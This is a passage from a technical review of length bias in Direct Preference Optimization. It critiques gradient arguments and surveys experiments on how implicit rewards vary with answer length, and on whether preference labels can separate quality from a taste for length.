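In magnitude, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the chosen answer's probability is π_θ(y_l | x)/π_θ(y_w | x) times the derivative with respect to the rejected answer's probability. An answer's probability shrinks quickly as tokens are added, so a longer chosen answer will usually be less probable than the rejected one and have the larger derivative. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO then mainly raises the probability of the long chosen answer. When the rejected answer is longer, DPO mainly lowers that answer's probability, which in their view need not make the model favour the shorter chosen answer. Together, these effects would make the model wordier.

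The derivation is based on *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024), with one change. Feng and colleagues differentiate the DPO loss with respect to π_θ/π_ref, the ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer, for both the chosen and rejected answers. At the start of training this ratio is 1 for every answer, long or short, so the two derivatives are equal in size. As the margin grows, the derivative for the rejected answer becomes larger, and they conclude that DPO mainly teaches a model what to avoid.

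The result thus depends on the choice of variable. Take a chosen answer of 200 tokens whose log-probability has risen from −300 to −296, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens whose log-probability has risen from −150 to −149:

| Variable | Derivative for chosen ÷ derivative for rejected (sizes) | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| π_θ (Liu and colleagues) | π_θ(y_l)/π_θ(y_w) | about 10^64 |
| π_θ/π_ref (Feng and colleagues) | e^(−Δ/β) | 0.05 |
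| log π_θ | 1 | 1 |

The loss, the model and the pair are the same in all three rows. Gradient descent doesn't adjust answer probabilities directly, however. It adjusts parameters, and the gradient of a probability with respect to the parameters is

∇π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y | x) · ∇log π_θ(y | x)

The chain rule multiplies this by the derivative with respect to π_θ(y | x), and the factors 1/π_θ(y | x) and π_θ(y | x) cancel. This leaves the original gradient, in which both answers have the same weight. The derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are −βσ(−Δ) and +βσ(−Δ), which are equal in size and opposite in sign throughout training.

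*3D-Properties* (2024) shows that the derivative with respect to the rejected answer's probability tends to infinity as that probability goes to zero. Its appendix corrects the argument by continuing the calculation to the token logits, where it finds the gradients of the two answers "at the same scale level". These gradients share a factor of approximately βe^(−Δ), which goes to zero in this limit, so the pair's updates shrink rather than grow without bound. According to the paper, the problem may still affect whole answers.

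Later papers have nevertheless repeated the argument. *InfoPO* (2025) applies it to the parameter gradient but ignores the factor π_θ(y | x) in ∇π_θ(y | x). Cho and colleagues give the correct parameter gradient, but later in the same paper they warn of unbounded updates caused by 1/π_θ(y_l | x). Raheja and Pochhi go further and state that the derivative with respect to the log-probability is larger for the rejected answer whenever the chosen answer is more probable. This is wrong because the two derivatives are always equal in size.

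Part of what Liu and colleagues describe does happen, but for a different reason. A longer answer has more token terms, so a step can change its log-probability more than that of the shorter answer. In the table of single steps above, the log-probability of the long chosen answer rose sharply. When the rejected answer was the long one, its log-probability fell sharply and that of the short chosen answer did not rise. Because the effect comes from a sum of bounded terms, doubling the length of an answer can roughly double its gradient, which is far less than a factor of 10^64.

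Their argument that this leads to verbosity is weaker. In the example with the end-token parameter, suppressing a long rejected answer shortens the model's answers exactly as much as promoting a long chosen answer lengthens them. This symmetry may not hold in a real model because, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) emphasises, DPO's loss does not determine which other answers gain the probability that the rejected answer loses. Some of it could go to other long answers, but that does not follow from the ratio of the derivatives and would have to be shown by experiment.

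### Confusing log-probabilities with log-ratios

Liu and colleagues agree with Lu and colleagues that length distorts DPO, but they disagree about the direction. Liu and colleagues divide the longer answer into a first part, as long as the shorter answer, and a second part containing the remaining tokens. They say the second part "directly decreases the reward". Lu and colleagues say that extra tokens increase the reward.

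The first claim is true of the log-probability under the trained model, because adding tokens can never raise it. But the implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios, each of which can be positive or negative, so neither paper's claim about direction holds in general.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* shows the same confusion when it says that DPO's unnormalised sum "implicitly penalizes verbosity", although a worked example in the same chapter distinguishes log-probability from log-ratio. In that example, which is about quantum entanglement, the chosen answer has a log-probability of −15.3 under the policy and −16.1 under the reference model, so its log-ratio is +0.8. The rejected answer has log-probabilities of −12.8 and −12.5, so its log-ratio is −0.3. The chosen answer therefore has the higher implicit reward, even though its log-probability under the policy is 2.5 lower.

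Liu and colleagues trained Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and recorded log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x) for pairs with different length gaps. The difference was generally negative when the chosen answer was longer and positive when the rejected answer was longer. They then recalculated it using only as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one had. For Llama2-13B-Chat, the average difference rose by 19.66 in pairs with a longer chosen answer and fell by 14.01 in pairs with a longer rejected answer. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, it rose by 18.37 and fell by 13.68. They infer that length affects the Llama 2 model more.

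Liu and colleagues say that this difference reflects the implicit reward, but the difference does not include the reference model. The same pattern would appear before the first training step, when every implicit reward is zero. The changes of 14 to 20 mainly reflect the log-probability each model assigns to the omitted text, and the two models also divide text into tokens differently.

Another problem with the "length sensitivity coefficient" is that it depends on benchmark performance. It comes from LD-DPO, a modified version of DPO that takes the probability of each token beyond the length of the shorter answer to the power α, which is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra tokens. The coefficient is 1 minus the α that produced the best benchmark results. The coefficient was 0.7 for Llama2-13B-Chat (α = 0.3), 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct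 (α = 0.5) and 0.4 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct (α = 0.6).

Liu and colleagues interpret a lower coefficient as a sign that a more capable model learns more from content and less from length. But the coefficient is a tuned training setting, and its definition does not compare implicit rewards with what they should be. Another benchmark or judge could favour a different α, and so change the coefficient, even if the DPO-trained model and its implicit rewards stayed the same. Liu and colleagues also ran all these experiments at β = 0.1 and encourage others to try different values, so the best α may depend on β as well.

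## What measurements of the implicit reward show

The direction of the length effect depends on the signs of the token log-ratios, and those depend on which answers a model scores. Measurements on offline pairs give different results from measurements on a model's own answers. Lu and colleagues instead scored the same test pairs throughout and varied the training data.

### Training only on longer or only on shorter winners

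Lu and colleagues drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from a version of UltraFeedback with about 61,000 pairs, selecting by length alone. The chosen answer is always longer than the rejected one in the "long" subset and always shorter in the "short" subset. They ran ordinary DPO on each subset and on the full dataset, starting each time from Tulu2-13B-SFT, an open model with 13 billion parameters. During training they tracked the reward margin on a common test set.

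The margin of the model trained on the long subset followed much the same course as that of the model trained on all pairs. With the short subset, the margin collapsed. Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO had underestimated the rewards of short chosen answers. They also tested the models on school mathematics (GSM8K), checkable instructions (IFEval), physical common sense (PiQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and recognising true statements (TruthfulQA):

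| Benchmark | Starting model | After long subset | After short subset | After all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.56 | 41.24 | 34.50 | 42.61 |
| IFEval | 37.17 | 37.89 | 6.00 | 43.76 |
| PiQA | 81.39 | 81.28 | 77.09 | 81.77 |
| MMLU | 55.53 | 55.86 | 54.87 | 55.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 33.78 | 38.68 | 30.48 | 35.86 |
| Average | 49.69 | 50.99 | 40.59 | 51.97 |

The model trained on the long subset averaged 50.99, against 51.97 for the full dataset. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to overestimated rewards. But the long subset has fewer than half as many pairs, which could easily lower the average by a point, and the model still improved on its starting score.

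Training on the short subset had a much larger effect, lowering the average score to 9 points below the starting model's. IFEval accounts for about two thirds of the loss. Some IFEval instructions require long responses, such as more than 400 words, and a model trained to be brief would fail them. But most IFEval instructions concern other things, and the mathematics and common sense scores also fell, so the damage was not limited to producing shorter responses.

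The experiment does not show that summing over tokens caused the collapse. The shorter answer won in every pair of the short subset, so any method trained on these pairs can reduce its loss by favoring short answers. The sizes of the subsets imply that the shorter answer wins in at least 44% of all UltraFeedback pairs and the longer one in at most 56%. If the test set has a similar mix, a model that rewards brevity will get about half of it wrong, and its average margin will be poor. A separate reward model trained on the same subset might do as badly, but Lu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

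The two subsets may also differ in content. A short answer may win because the prompt asks for something brief, or because the longer answer rambles or contains an error. When Lu and colleagues trained on the same short subset but sampled equally many tokens from both answers, the average score was 49.73, which is evidence that content is not the whole explanation. But sampling also weakens the push towards shorter answers, halving it on average in the earlier example with a single end-token parameter and answers of 100 and 200 tokens. So the extra tokens of the rejected answers probably contributed to the damage, but not necessarily by making the margins too low.

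The collapse is also hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' expectation that pairs with a shorter chosen answer contribute less to training. If they did, a model trained only on such pairs should stay close to its starting point, but this one moved far from it. The actual weight, σ(−Δ), stays high when margins are low, so these pairs would have kept changing the model through all three passes over the data. As the previous section showed, training steps against a long rejected answer can make both answers less likely. Hundreds of such steps might damage a model's general abilities, which would explain the lower mathematics score. Tracking the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers separately would test this explanation.

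Park and colleagues tested this claim more directly. They first measured how much longer DPO made the answers, then checked whether a single trained model's implicit reward rose with response length.

### From a small length preference to much longer answers

Park and colleagues used two datasets with human judgments. In HH, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected answers 75.7. In TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation data, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviations of length, which are about 74 tokens in HH and about 14 in TL;DR.

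They trained Pythia 2.8B on each dataset with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, then sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the datasets, and lower values of β gave longer answers. On HH with β = 0.1, the answers had almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass over the data.

Park and colleagues consider this growth out of proportion to the small preference in the data, and attribute it to how the implicit reward behaves on answers unlike those in training. A rough calculation suggests that DPO's objective could produce this much growth even if the implicit reward fitted the labels perfectly.

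Suppose each extra token raises the annotators' log-odds by a small amount s, and the two answers in a pair have independent lengths with variance v. Chosen answers will then be longer than rejected ones by about s·v tokens on average. The optimal model multiplies the reference model's probability of an answer of n tokens by a factor proportional to e^(sn/β). If the reference model's lengths are normally distributed with the same variance v, this raises the average length by s·v/β. So

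expected growth in average length ≈ average length gap in the data / β

For TL;DR with β = 0.1, the average length is expected to grow by 2.7/0.1 = 27 tokens, from about 37 to 64. The expected growth is 5 tokens at β = 0.5 and 54 at β = 0.05. The lengths in HH are too skewed to model with a normal distribution. If we assume instead that the reference model stops with the same probability after every token, then by the same reasoning, the average should grow from about 80 tokens to about 180 at β = 0.1.

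These figures assume that length affects the labels linearly, that nothing else about an answer varies with its length, and that training reaches the optimum. They are close enough to what Park and colleagues observed to show that a doubling in answer length is not in itself evidence of a faulty reward. The implicit reward could match the annotators' log-odds exactly and still be too high for long answers relative to their quality, if annotators favour length for its own sake.

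Other experiments found less growth. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), the study by Singhal and colleagues that Malladi cites, includes DPO runs on three datasets. Park and colleagues also trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, and Lu and colleagues trained two larger models on the same dataset:

| Study | Model or dataset | Average length before DPO | After DPO | Change |
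|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Long Way to Go* | RLCD (synthetic preferences) | 59 | 68 | +15% |
| *A Long Way to Go* | Stack Exchange | 203 | 248 | +22% |
| *A Long Way to Go* | WebGPT | 100 | 164 | +64% |
| Park and colleagues | Phi-2 on UltraFeedback | 252 | 276 | +9% |
| Lu and colleagues | Tulu2-13B-SFT on UltraFeedback | 262 | 372 | +42% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback | 421 | 422 | 0% |

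Training on UltraFeedback lengthened one model's answers by 9% and another's by 42%, but did not lengthen a third's, so neither the loss nor the dataset determines the growth on its own. Lu and colleagues suggest that the third model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, kept its answer length because its developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning and DPO. At the other extreme, their Pythia 2.8B model averaged 250 tokens per answer after DPO on HH. They had capped its answers at 256 tokens, so most must have reached or come close to the limit.

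### Implicit reward and length in offline pairs

Park and colleagues also regressed the implicit reward on answer length, separately for the datasets' chosen answers, their rejected answers and the DPO model's own answers. They found weak or no correlation for the datasets' answers. If extra tokens routinely raised the reward, as Lu and colleagues claim, the longer answers in the datasets should have had clearly higher rewards.

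A weak positive correlation would be consistent with a good fit to the labels. The calculation above implies that each extra token in TL;DR raises the log-odds of an answer being preferred by about 0.0145. An answer one standard deviation longer than average should then have a reward 0.2 higher. If differences other than length give rewards a standard deviation of 1, length explains about 4% of the variance, which would be hard to see in a scatter plot.

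The expectation results predict a negative average reward for answers that the reference model might have written. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows such an average for DPO and two related methods, all applied to Pythia models on TL;DR. It plots the models' win rates against the square root of minus the average implicit reward of held-out chosen answers, which makes sense only if the average is below zero. As the average became more negative, win rates first improved and then declined.

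A negative average is compatible with a near-zero correlation. When a model has become wordier, its shift towards long answers raises their implicit rewards, but differences in content can lower them. These effects could roughly cancel in Park and colleagues' data, but this is a conjecture because their regressions do not separate the two effects.

The correlation on offline pairs was negative in some runs with a strong length penalty. Park and colleagues added α times the length gap (chosen minus rejected) to the margin inside the loss, so training fits the labels with the sum of the implicit reward and α times the answer's length. If each token changes the log-odds by s, the implicit reward should change by s − α per token. On TL;DR, with their highest penalty of 0.05 per token, that is about 0.0145 − 0.05, or −0.035. On HH, with a penalty of 0.01, it is about −0.009. The negative correlation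 therefore shows that the penalty took effect, not that ordinary DPO underestimates long answers.

Qi and colleagues provide further evidence that the implicit reward does not depend mainly on length in offline pairs. They truncated the answers in a Skywork dataset of about 80,000 pairs and recalculated the implicit rewards. Agreement with human labels was already high when they kept only the opening of each answer, and it rose as they kept more. They truncated both by proportion, which preserves the ratio between the two answers' lengths, and by number of tokens, which removes the length gap except where an answer ends before the cut. Where the gap is removed, a difference in length cannot explain the agreement. The improvement from keeping more of each answer could come from the additional content, the length gap or both.

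A model's performance on offline pairs may be a poor predictor of the quality of the answers it writes. In *Scaling Laws*, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation across DPO models between the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs and the win rate of the model's answers.

### Implicit reward and length in the model's own answers

Park and colleagues found that length explained 30–46% of the variance in the implicit reward on the DPO models' own answers, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68. The range includes the models with a length penalty, and runs with other values of β gave a similar pattern.

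Some of the contrast with offline pairs may come from the wider range of lengths. Suppose the implicit reward rises by the same 0.0145 per token in both cases, and all other influences again have a standard deviation of 1. Length then explains 4% of the variance if the standard deviation of answer lengths is 14 tokens, as in TL;DR, but 34% if it is 50 tokens. The percentage can therefore be much higher without a stronger effect per token. This explanation works less well for HH, where the lengths in the dataset already vary widely.

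A single slope also cannot explain the results with a strong penalty, where the correlation was negative on offline pairs but the models' own answers still showed what Park and colleagues describe as a significant length bias. The reward could be nonlinear in length, for example falling slightly up to 80 tokens and rising after that, or it could respond differently to the kind of text the DPO model writes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) defines a reward's reliance on features such as length as the coefficients of the best linear fit, and notes that these depend on the distribution of answers as well as on the reward. A regression on offline pairs therefore cannot establish how the same reward varies with length in the model's own answers.

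The result agrees with the expectation results, which show that the running total of log-ratios, averaged over a model's own answers, cannot fall. This makes it less informative about causes. Every model is optimal for its own implicit reward by construction, because that reward is calculated from the model's probabilities. Park and colleagues infer from the trained model's optimality that the reward must be driving the long answers. But if a model writes long answers more often than its reference model, those answers will tend to have higher implicit rewards, whatever made the model wordier.

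However, a model can have a high average log-ratio without writing long answers. Some models that Park and colleagues trained with a length penalty and a low β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with β = 0.5, but had a higher KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence is the average log-ratio over a model's own answers, so these models had a higher average log-ratio at about the same length.

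Rafailov and colleagues extended the regressions to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, again using the models' own TL;DR summaries. Length explained much more of the variation for the smallest model than for the two larger ones, and more when the training settings kept the model closer to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesise that a model with limited capacity, or one kept close to its reference, relies more on simple features such as length.

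Their regression has no intercept, which forces the fitted line through zero and makes the result hard to compare with Park and colleagues'. Log-ratios on a model's own answers are positive on average. If they fitted the formula as written and calculated the share of variation explained relative to zero rather than the mean, length would seem to explain a lot even if every answer had the same positive log-ratio. The ordering by model size could then partly reflect differences in how much the lengths vary.

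Both sets of regressions also combine answers to different prompts, so the unknown β log Z(x) may distort them. Comparing several answers to one prompt avoids this problem.

*LaSeR* allows such a comparison for 32 solutions to one problem from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The running total rises in all 32. This is a stronger finding than the expectation result, which guarantees only that the average running total does not fall. But it comes from one problem and one model, which was trained with reinforcement learning, not DPO. *LaSeR* also states that the absolute value of the implicit reward grows in proportion to length, but a total can rise without being proportional to length.

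In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a DPO model, which the settings suggest was Zephyr-7B-beta, write 16 answers to each prompt. They ranked the answers by implicit reward and paired the highest-ranked, as the winner, with the lowest-ranked, as the loser, for another round of DPO. The winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. The model's developers had trained it on UltraFeedback, in which chosen and rejected answers are close to balanced in length.

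The large average difference in length between winners and losers means that longer answers tended to score higher. The greater variability of long answers' rewards cannot produce this difference by itself, because more variation around the same average would put more long answers among both the highest and the lowest of the 16, and the lengths of winners and losers would balance out. Chen and colleagues had to subtract 0.023 per character from the reward to bring the average difference down to −21 characters.

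Those longer answers may have been better. Chen and colleagues took 500 pairs from the first round of their procedure and asked GPT-4o which answer was better. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choice on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 comparisons. So the implicit reward did reflect something that affected GPT-4o's choices. That could partly be length, because GPT-4o may also favor longer answers and the agreement rates do not take length into account.

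The implicit reward's advantage may also be limited to a model's own answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, the implicit reward was less accurate than a separate reward model on all three datasets (78% against 80% on RLCD, 62% against 70% on Stack Exchange and 57% against 62% on WebGPT).

### Longer answers from beam search

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues studied length by changing how a DPO model generates answers. They replaced ordinary token-by-token sampling with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at every step and extends each of them. They tested three Pythia 2.8B models with different values of β on 256 held-out TL;DR prompts, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's preferred ones.

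Keeping five partial answers improved win rates by 10–15% over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and win rates fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer text. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation of the learned reward. They argue that, for an optimal model, searching for the answer that best combines reward and closeness to the reference model amounts to searching for the answer with the highest log-probability.

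Beam search does not calculate a log-ratio, so its long answers need not have high implicit rewards. An answer that is very probable under both the trained model and the reference model could have a log-ratio near zero.

The growth in length is also surprising because the search looks for high log-probability, and each additional token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. The models may have become very unlikely to stop and fallen into repetitive text, in which each next token is almost certain. The search could also have favoured long answers by dividing each answer's log-probability by its length before comparing them, as some implementations do. Running the same search on the reference model would show how much of the growth came from DPO.

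### The direction of the length effect by study

The table lists the studies that directly address how the implicit reward varies with length. "Positive" means that longer answers had higher implicit rewards. If a study reports only the share of variance that length explains, the table gives the direction the researchers described.

| Study | Answers scored | Model | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
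| Lu and colleagues | UltraFeedback test pairs | Tulu2-13B-SFT after DPO on long, short or all pairs | Not isolated, because the training data varied |
| Park and colleagues | HH and TL;DR offline pairs | Pythia 2.8B after DPO | Weak or none |
| Park and colleagues | HH and TL;DR offline pairs | Pythia 2.8B after DPO with a strong length penalty | Negative in some runs |
| Park and colleagues | The model's own answers | Pythia 2.8B after DPO, with and without a penalty | Positive; length explains 30–46% of variance |
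| Rafailov and colleagues (*Scaling Laws*) | The model's own TL;DR summaries | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | Positive; length explains most for the 1B model |
| Chen and colleagues | Best and worst of 16 own answers per prompt | A DPO model, probably Zephyr-7B-beta | Positive; winners 1,031 characters longer |
| *LaSeR* | 32 own solutions to one AIME problem | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B (reinforcement learning, not DPO) | Positive; running total rises in all 32 |

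## Whether preference labels can show that a length effect is an error

Implicit rewards rose with length in every study that scored a model's own answers. If the reward is meant to match the annotators' log-odds, this is an error only if the reward rises faster with length than the annotators' preference does, which can be checked from the labels. If it is meant to match true quality, this is an error only if the reward rises faster than the answers improve. Labels alone can't show that, because it depends on why annotators chose the longer answer.

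### Evidence that longer answers contain more

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of length from that of information. They had GPT-4 answer the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark under various instructions, then had GPT-4 judge each answer against its ordinary answer to the same prompt. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But when they pasted the ordinary answer three times, the repeated answer won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. The win rate rose from 21% for answers of up to 200 words to 71% for answers of 600–800 words, then fell to 67% for answers of 800–1,000 words.

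GPT-4 therefore did not simply reward extra tokens. Hu and colleagues conclude that length matters mainly through "information mass", which they measure as an entropy. But this measure does not show whether the information is useful. The answers with unrelated detail had about as much information mass as the ordinary answers and still lost.

They also asked 25 people to compare GPT-4's answers. Against the ordinary answers, detailed ones won 61.6% of the time and concise ones 10.8%. When the opposing answer came from the same range of lengths, the figures were 56.0% and 29.6%. Both figures were still about half as far from 50% as before, so people were responding to more than length. The half that disappeared could be due to length or content, because longer answers usually contain more.

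A study of lawyers has the same ambiguity. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality, set by instructions about depth, precision and similar traits. Practising lawyers preferred the higher-quality document in 66.9% of comparisons, but the higher-quality documents were also longer. For 300 comparisons, the researchers regenerated the lower-quality document to make it the longer one, and lawyers judged the pairs again.

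Yang and colleagues associate about 66% of the original advantage over chance with length, assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. If the effects of length and of everything else add up, the lawyers must have preferred the longer, lower-quality document slightly more often than not after the reversal. Yang and colleagues do not call this a length bias, because good legal work often has to cover edge cases, which takes space. The regenerated documents may have gained substance as well as length.

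### Evidence of a preference for length itself

Padding an answer without adding information gives a cleaner test. *Judging the Judges* (2026) applies this test to language models used as judges. In 50 pairs, the longer answer elaborates on the shorter one without adding facts. In another 25, the shorter answer is a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. A model that judges only by length should pick the longer answer in both sets, while one that judges only by quality should pick it only in the second.

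Three of the judges preferred the padded answers, with a bias of 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. They also chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88–100% of cases. Since language models label many preference datasets, the labels can reflect both a preference for complete answers and a preference for padding.

The evidence about people is weaker. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger and the rest stayed roughly the same. Reward models and language-model judges preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the features' average correlation with people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices. This counts against a general human taste for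 surface features, though an average over five features may not hold for length. The rewriting was also imperfect. In the paper's example, the wordier answer about exercise adds specific activities, a daily duration and an effect on cortisol.

People may also like extra length only up to a point. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, human annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the length gap was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was pronounced. A preference for longer answers can also conflict with safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, but that preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria.

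*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction for length but leaves open whether a length effect is an error. It lists as a limitation that people's true preferences may depend on length, since thorough explanations often earn higher ratings and some users ask for long answers.

### Why more labels cannot settle it

Ferrara and colleagues examined MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 identified annotators compared pairs of answers, with four annotators per pair. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the judgments, which gives log-odds of 0.99. Requiring three times as many words raised the log-odds only to 1.05. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no number of such judgments is enough to determine how much of the 0.99 comes from quality and how much from bias.

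In their model, annotator k prefers y_1 to y_2 with log-odds

r(y_1) − r(y_2) + θ_k(g(y_1) − g(y_2))

where r is the latent reward, g is the attribute and θ_k is the annotator's bias towards it. For length, let g(y) be |y|, the number of tokens, so that θ_k is a bonus per token. Now add c|y| to the reward of every answer and subtract c from every annotator's bias. The log-odds become

[r(y_1) + c|y_1|] − [r(y_2) + c|y_2|] + (θ_k − c)(|y_1| − |y_2|)

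= r(y_1) − r(y_2) + θ_k(|y_1| − |y_2|)

The terms with c cancel, so every judgment keeps its probability. Any set of labels is therefore equally likely under both explanations.

For example, suppose two annotators, A and B, compare an answer with one that is 100 tokens shorter. A prefers the longer answer with log-odds of 1.3 (79% of the time) and B with log-odds of 0.7 (67%). The table gives three explanations of these preferences, each differing from the next by c = 0.005 per token. The last column shows how much the optimal model for each explanation would raise the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one, relative to the reference model, if β = 0.1.

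| Explanation | Quality lead of longer answer | Bias of A | Bias of B | Log-odds, A / B | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a taste for length | 0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 / 0.7 | 1 |
| Some of each | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.3 / 0.7 | 148 |
| Mostly quality | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.3 / 0.7 | about 22,000 |

All three fit the labels equally well, but the resulting models behave very differently. Ordinary DPO has no bias terms. If annotators A and B label equally often, it fits their combined choices with a margin of about 0.98, close to the quality lead in the last row. It therefore treats nearly everything the annotators have in common as quality.

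### What the judgments do determine

In every row of the table, A's bias exceeds B's by 0.6, or 0.006 per token. Two annotators who judge the same pair face the same difference in quality, so any difference between their log-odds must come from their biases. If A shares a pair with B, and B shares another with a third annotator, all three can be compared. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the differences between annotators' biases are determined whenever chains of shared pairs connect all the annotators, provided the answers in each pair in the chain differ in the attribute. Their proof is for an attribute that an answer either has or lacks, but the same argument works for token counts, because it requires only that the lengths differ.

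Many datasets don't meet this condition. If no two annotators label the same pair, even the differences between them can't be determined without further assumptions about the reward. If a single language model supplied all the labels, there is no other annotator to compare it with. In a dataset like MultiPref, the differences show which annotators like length more than others, but not whether the average annotator likes it too much.

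Pairs of equal length can't show whether a length effect is an error either. The length bias cancels in them, so they show differences in quality between responses of the same length, but not how quality changes with length. One could assume that quality depends only on, for example, the number of correct facts, estimate the value of a fact from equal-length pairs, and apply that estimate to pairs of different lengths. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it allows any reward function, but the result would depend on the assumption about quality.

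*Reward Bias Substitution* reaches a similar conclusion about features in general: preference data alone cannot fully identify which ones are spurious. Length is a hard case because it can affect the reward through several mechanisms at once. (The paper also proves a limit on tests that use labelled data, which belongs to the next section.)

Padding experiments avoid the problem by adding information that ordinary labels lack. If researchers know that the extra text is worthless, the quality difference is zero and the annotators' log-odds measure their bias. Ferrara and colleagues suggest getting such information from a small set of judgments by annotators known to be unbiased. For length, though, someone must first decide how an unbiased annotator would judge a longer answer.

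### Two ways to choose c

Without such information, developers have to choose c themselves. Ferrara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first keeps the reference model's odds between an answer with the attribute and the same answer without it, which treats all of the annotators' shared preference for the attribute as bias.

The second sets a target rate. If the reference model produces the attribute with probability p and the target is t, the reward needs an extra

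c = β[log(t/(1 − t)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

for answers with the attribute. In one of their experiments, models sign their answers with a first name. A reference model chose a name typical of women with probability 0.465. Reaching 0.5 with β = 0.1 takes c = 0.014. For a DPO model that did so with probability 0.967, it takes −0.34.

A target of one half makes sense for names, but Ferrara and colleagues argue that length has no comparable fair value, which leaves the reference model as the only sensible standard. Under that standard, a wordy reference model produces a wordy trained model, and if longer answers to these prompts are better, that improvement is lost.

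Developers can still set a target length for practical reasons. One company may want short answers for a phone screen and another thorough legal memos. They could choose different values of c with the same labels, and their models would fit those labels equally well. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice normative because it depends on what the model should do, which the labels don't determine.

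### A second source of error: rewards the model cannot represent

Even if every annotator judged only quality, the implicit reward could still be wrong. Gopalan and colleagues prove that with unlimited labels, DPO finds the reward, among those the model can represent, that minimises

Σ n_ij · KL(p_ij ‖ q_ij)

Here n_ij is the number of times annotators compared answers i and j, p_ij is the true probability that they prefer i, and q_ij is the probability that the fitted reward implies. If the model can represent the true reward, every term can be zero, so the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts act as weights on the terms.

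In their example from the first section, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, the reference model gives each answer a probability of 1/3, and the trained model's probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Apart from a shared constant, its implicit rewards are a, −a and 0, where a = βθ. The fitted value of a depends on which pairs the annotators compared:

| Pairs compared | Fitted a | First minus second (true: −1) | First minus third (true: +1) | Second minus third (true: +2) |
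|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only first and third | 1 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Only first and second | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Only second and third | −2 | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| All three equally often | −0.43 | −0.85 | −0.43 | +0.43 |

Gopalan and colleagues emphasise the failure in the first row, where the model ranks the best answer last. With β = 1, its probability for that answer falls from 0.33 to 0.09, and the average true reward of its answers falls from 2 to 1.85. They also point out that the model ranks the best answer first in the second row. If annotators compare the other two pairs equally often, the first answer ranks above the second once comparisons of the first and third make up more than about 65% of the data. Collecting more labels in the same proportions does not change these results.

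### What this implies when the longer answer usually wins

The example does not involve length. Applying it to length is an inference from the theorem, which Gopalan and colleagues neither make nor test.

Suppose there are two kinds of pairs. In one, the longer answer adds useful detail and annotators prefer it with log-odds of +1. In the other, it adds only padding, and their log-odds for it are −1. A model that can tell the two apart would learn both values, whatever the mix. But suppose the model can learn only one bonus for being the longer answer. The best fit is then the log-odds of the longer answer's overall win rate:

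| Share of pairs with useful detail | Longer answer wins | Fitted bonus | Error for useful detail | Error for padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | +0.57 | −0.43 | +1.57 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 20% | 36% | −0.57 | −1.57 | +0.43 |

When the longer answer wins in most pairs, the reward overestimates padded answers by a lot and underestimates useful long answers by a little, compared with both the annotators' log-odds and true quality. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often removes the bonus for length, but the reward is still wrong for both padded answers and useful long ones.

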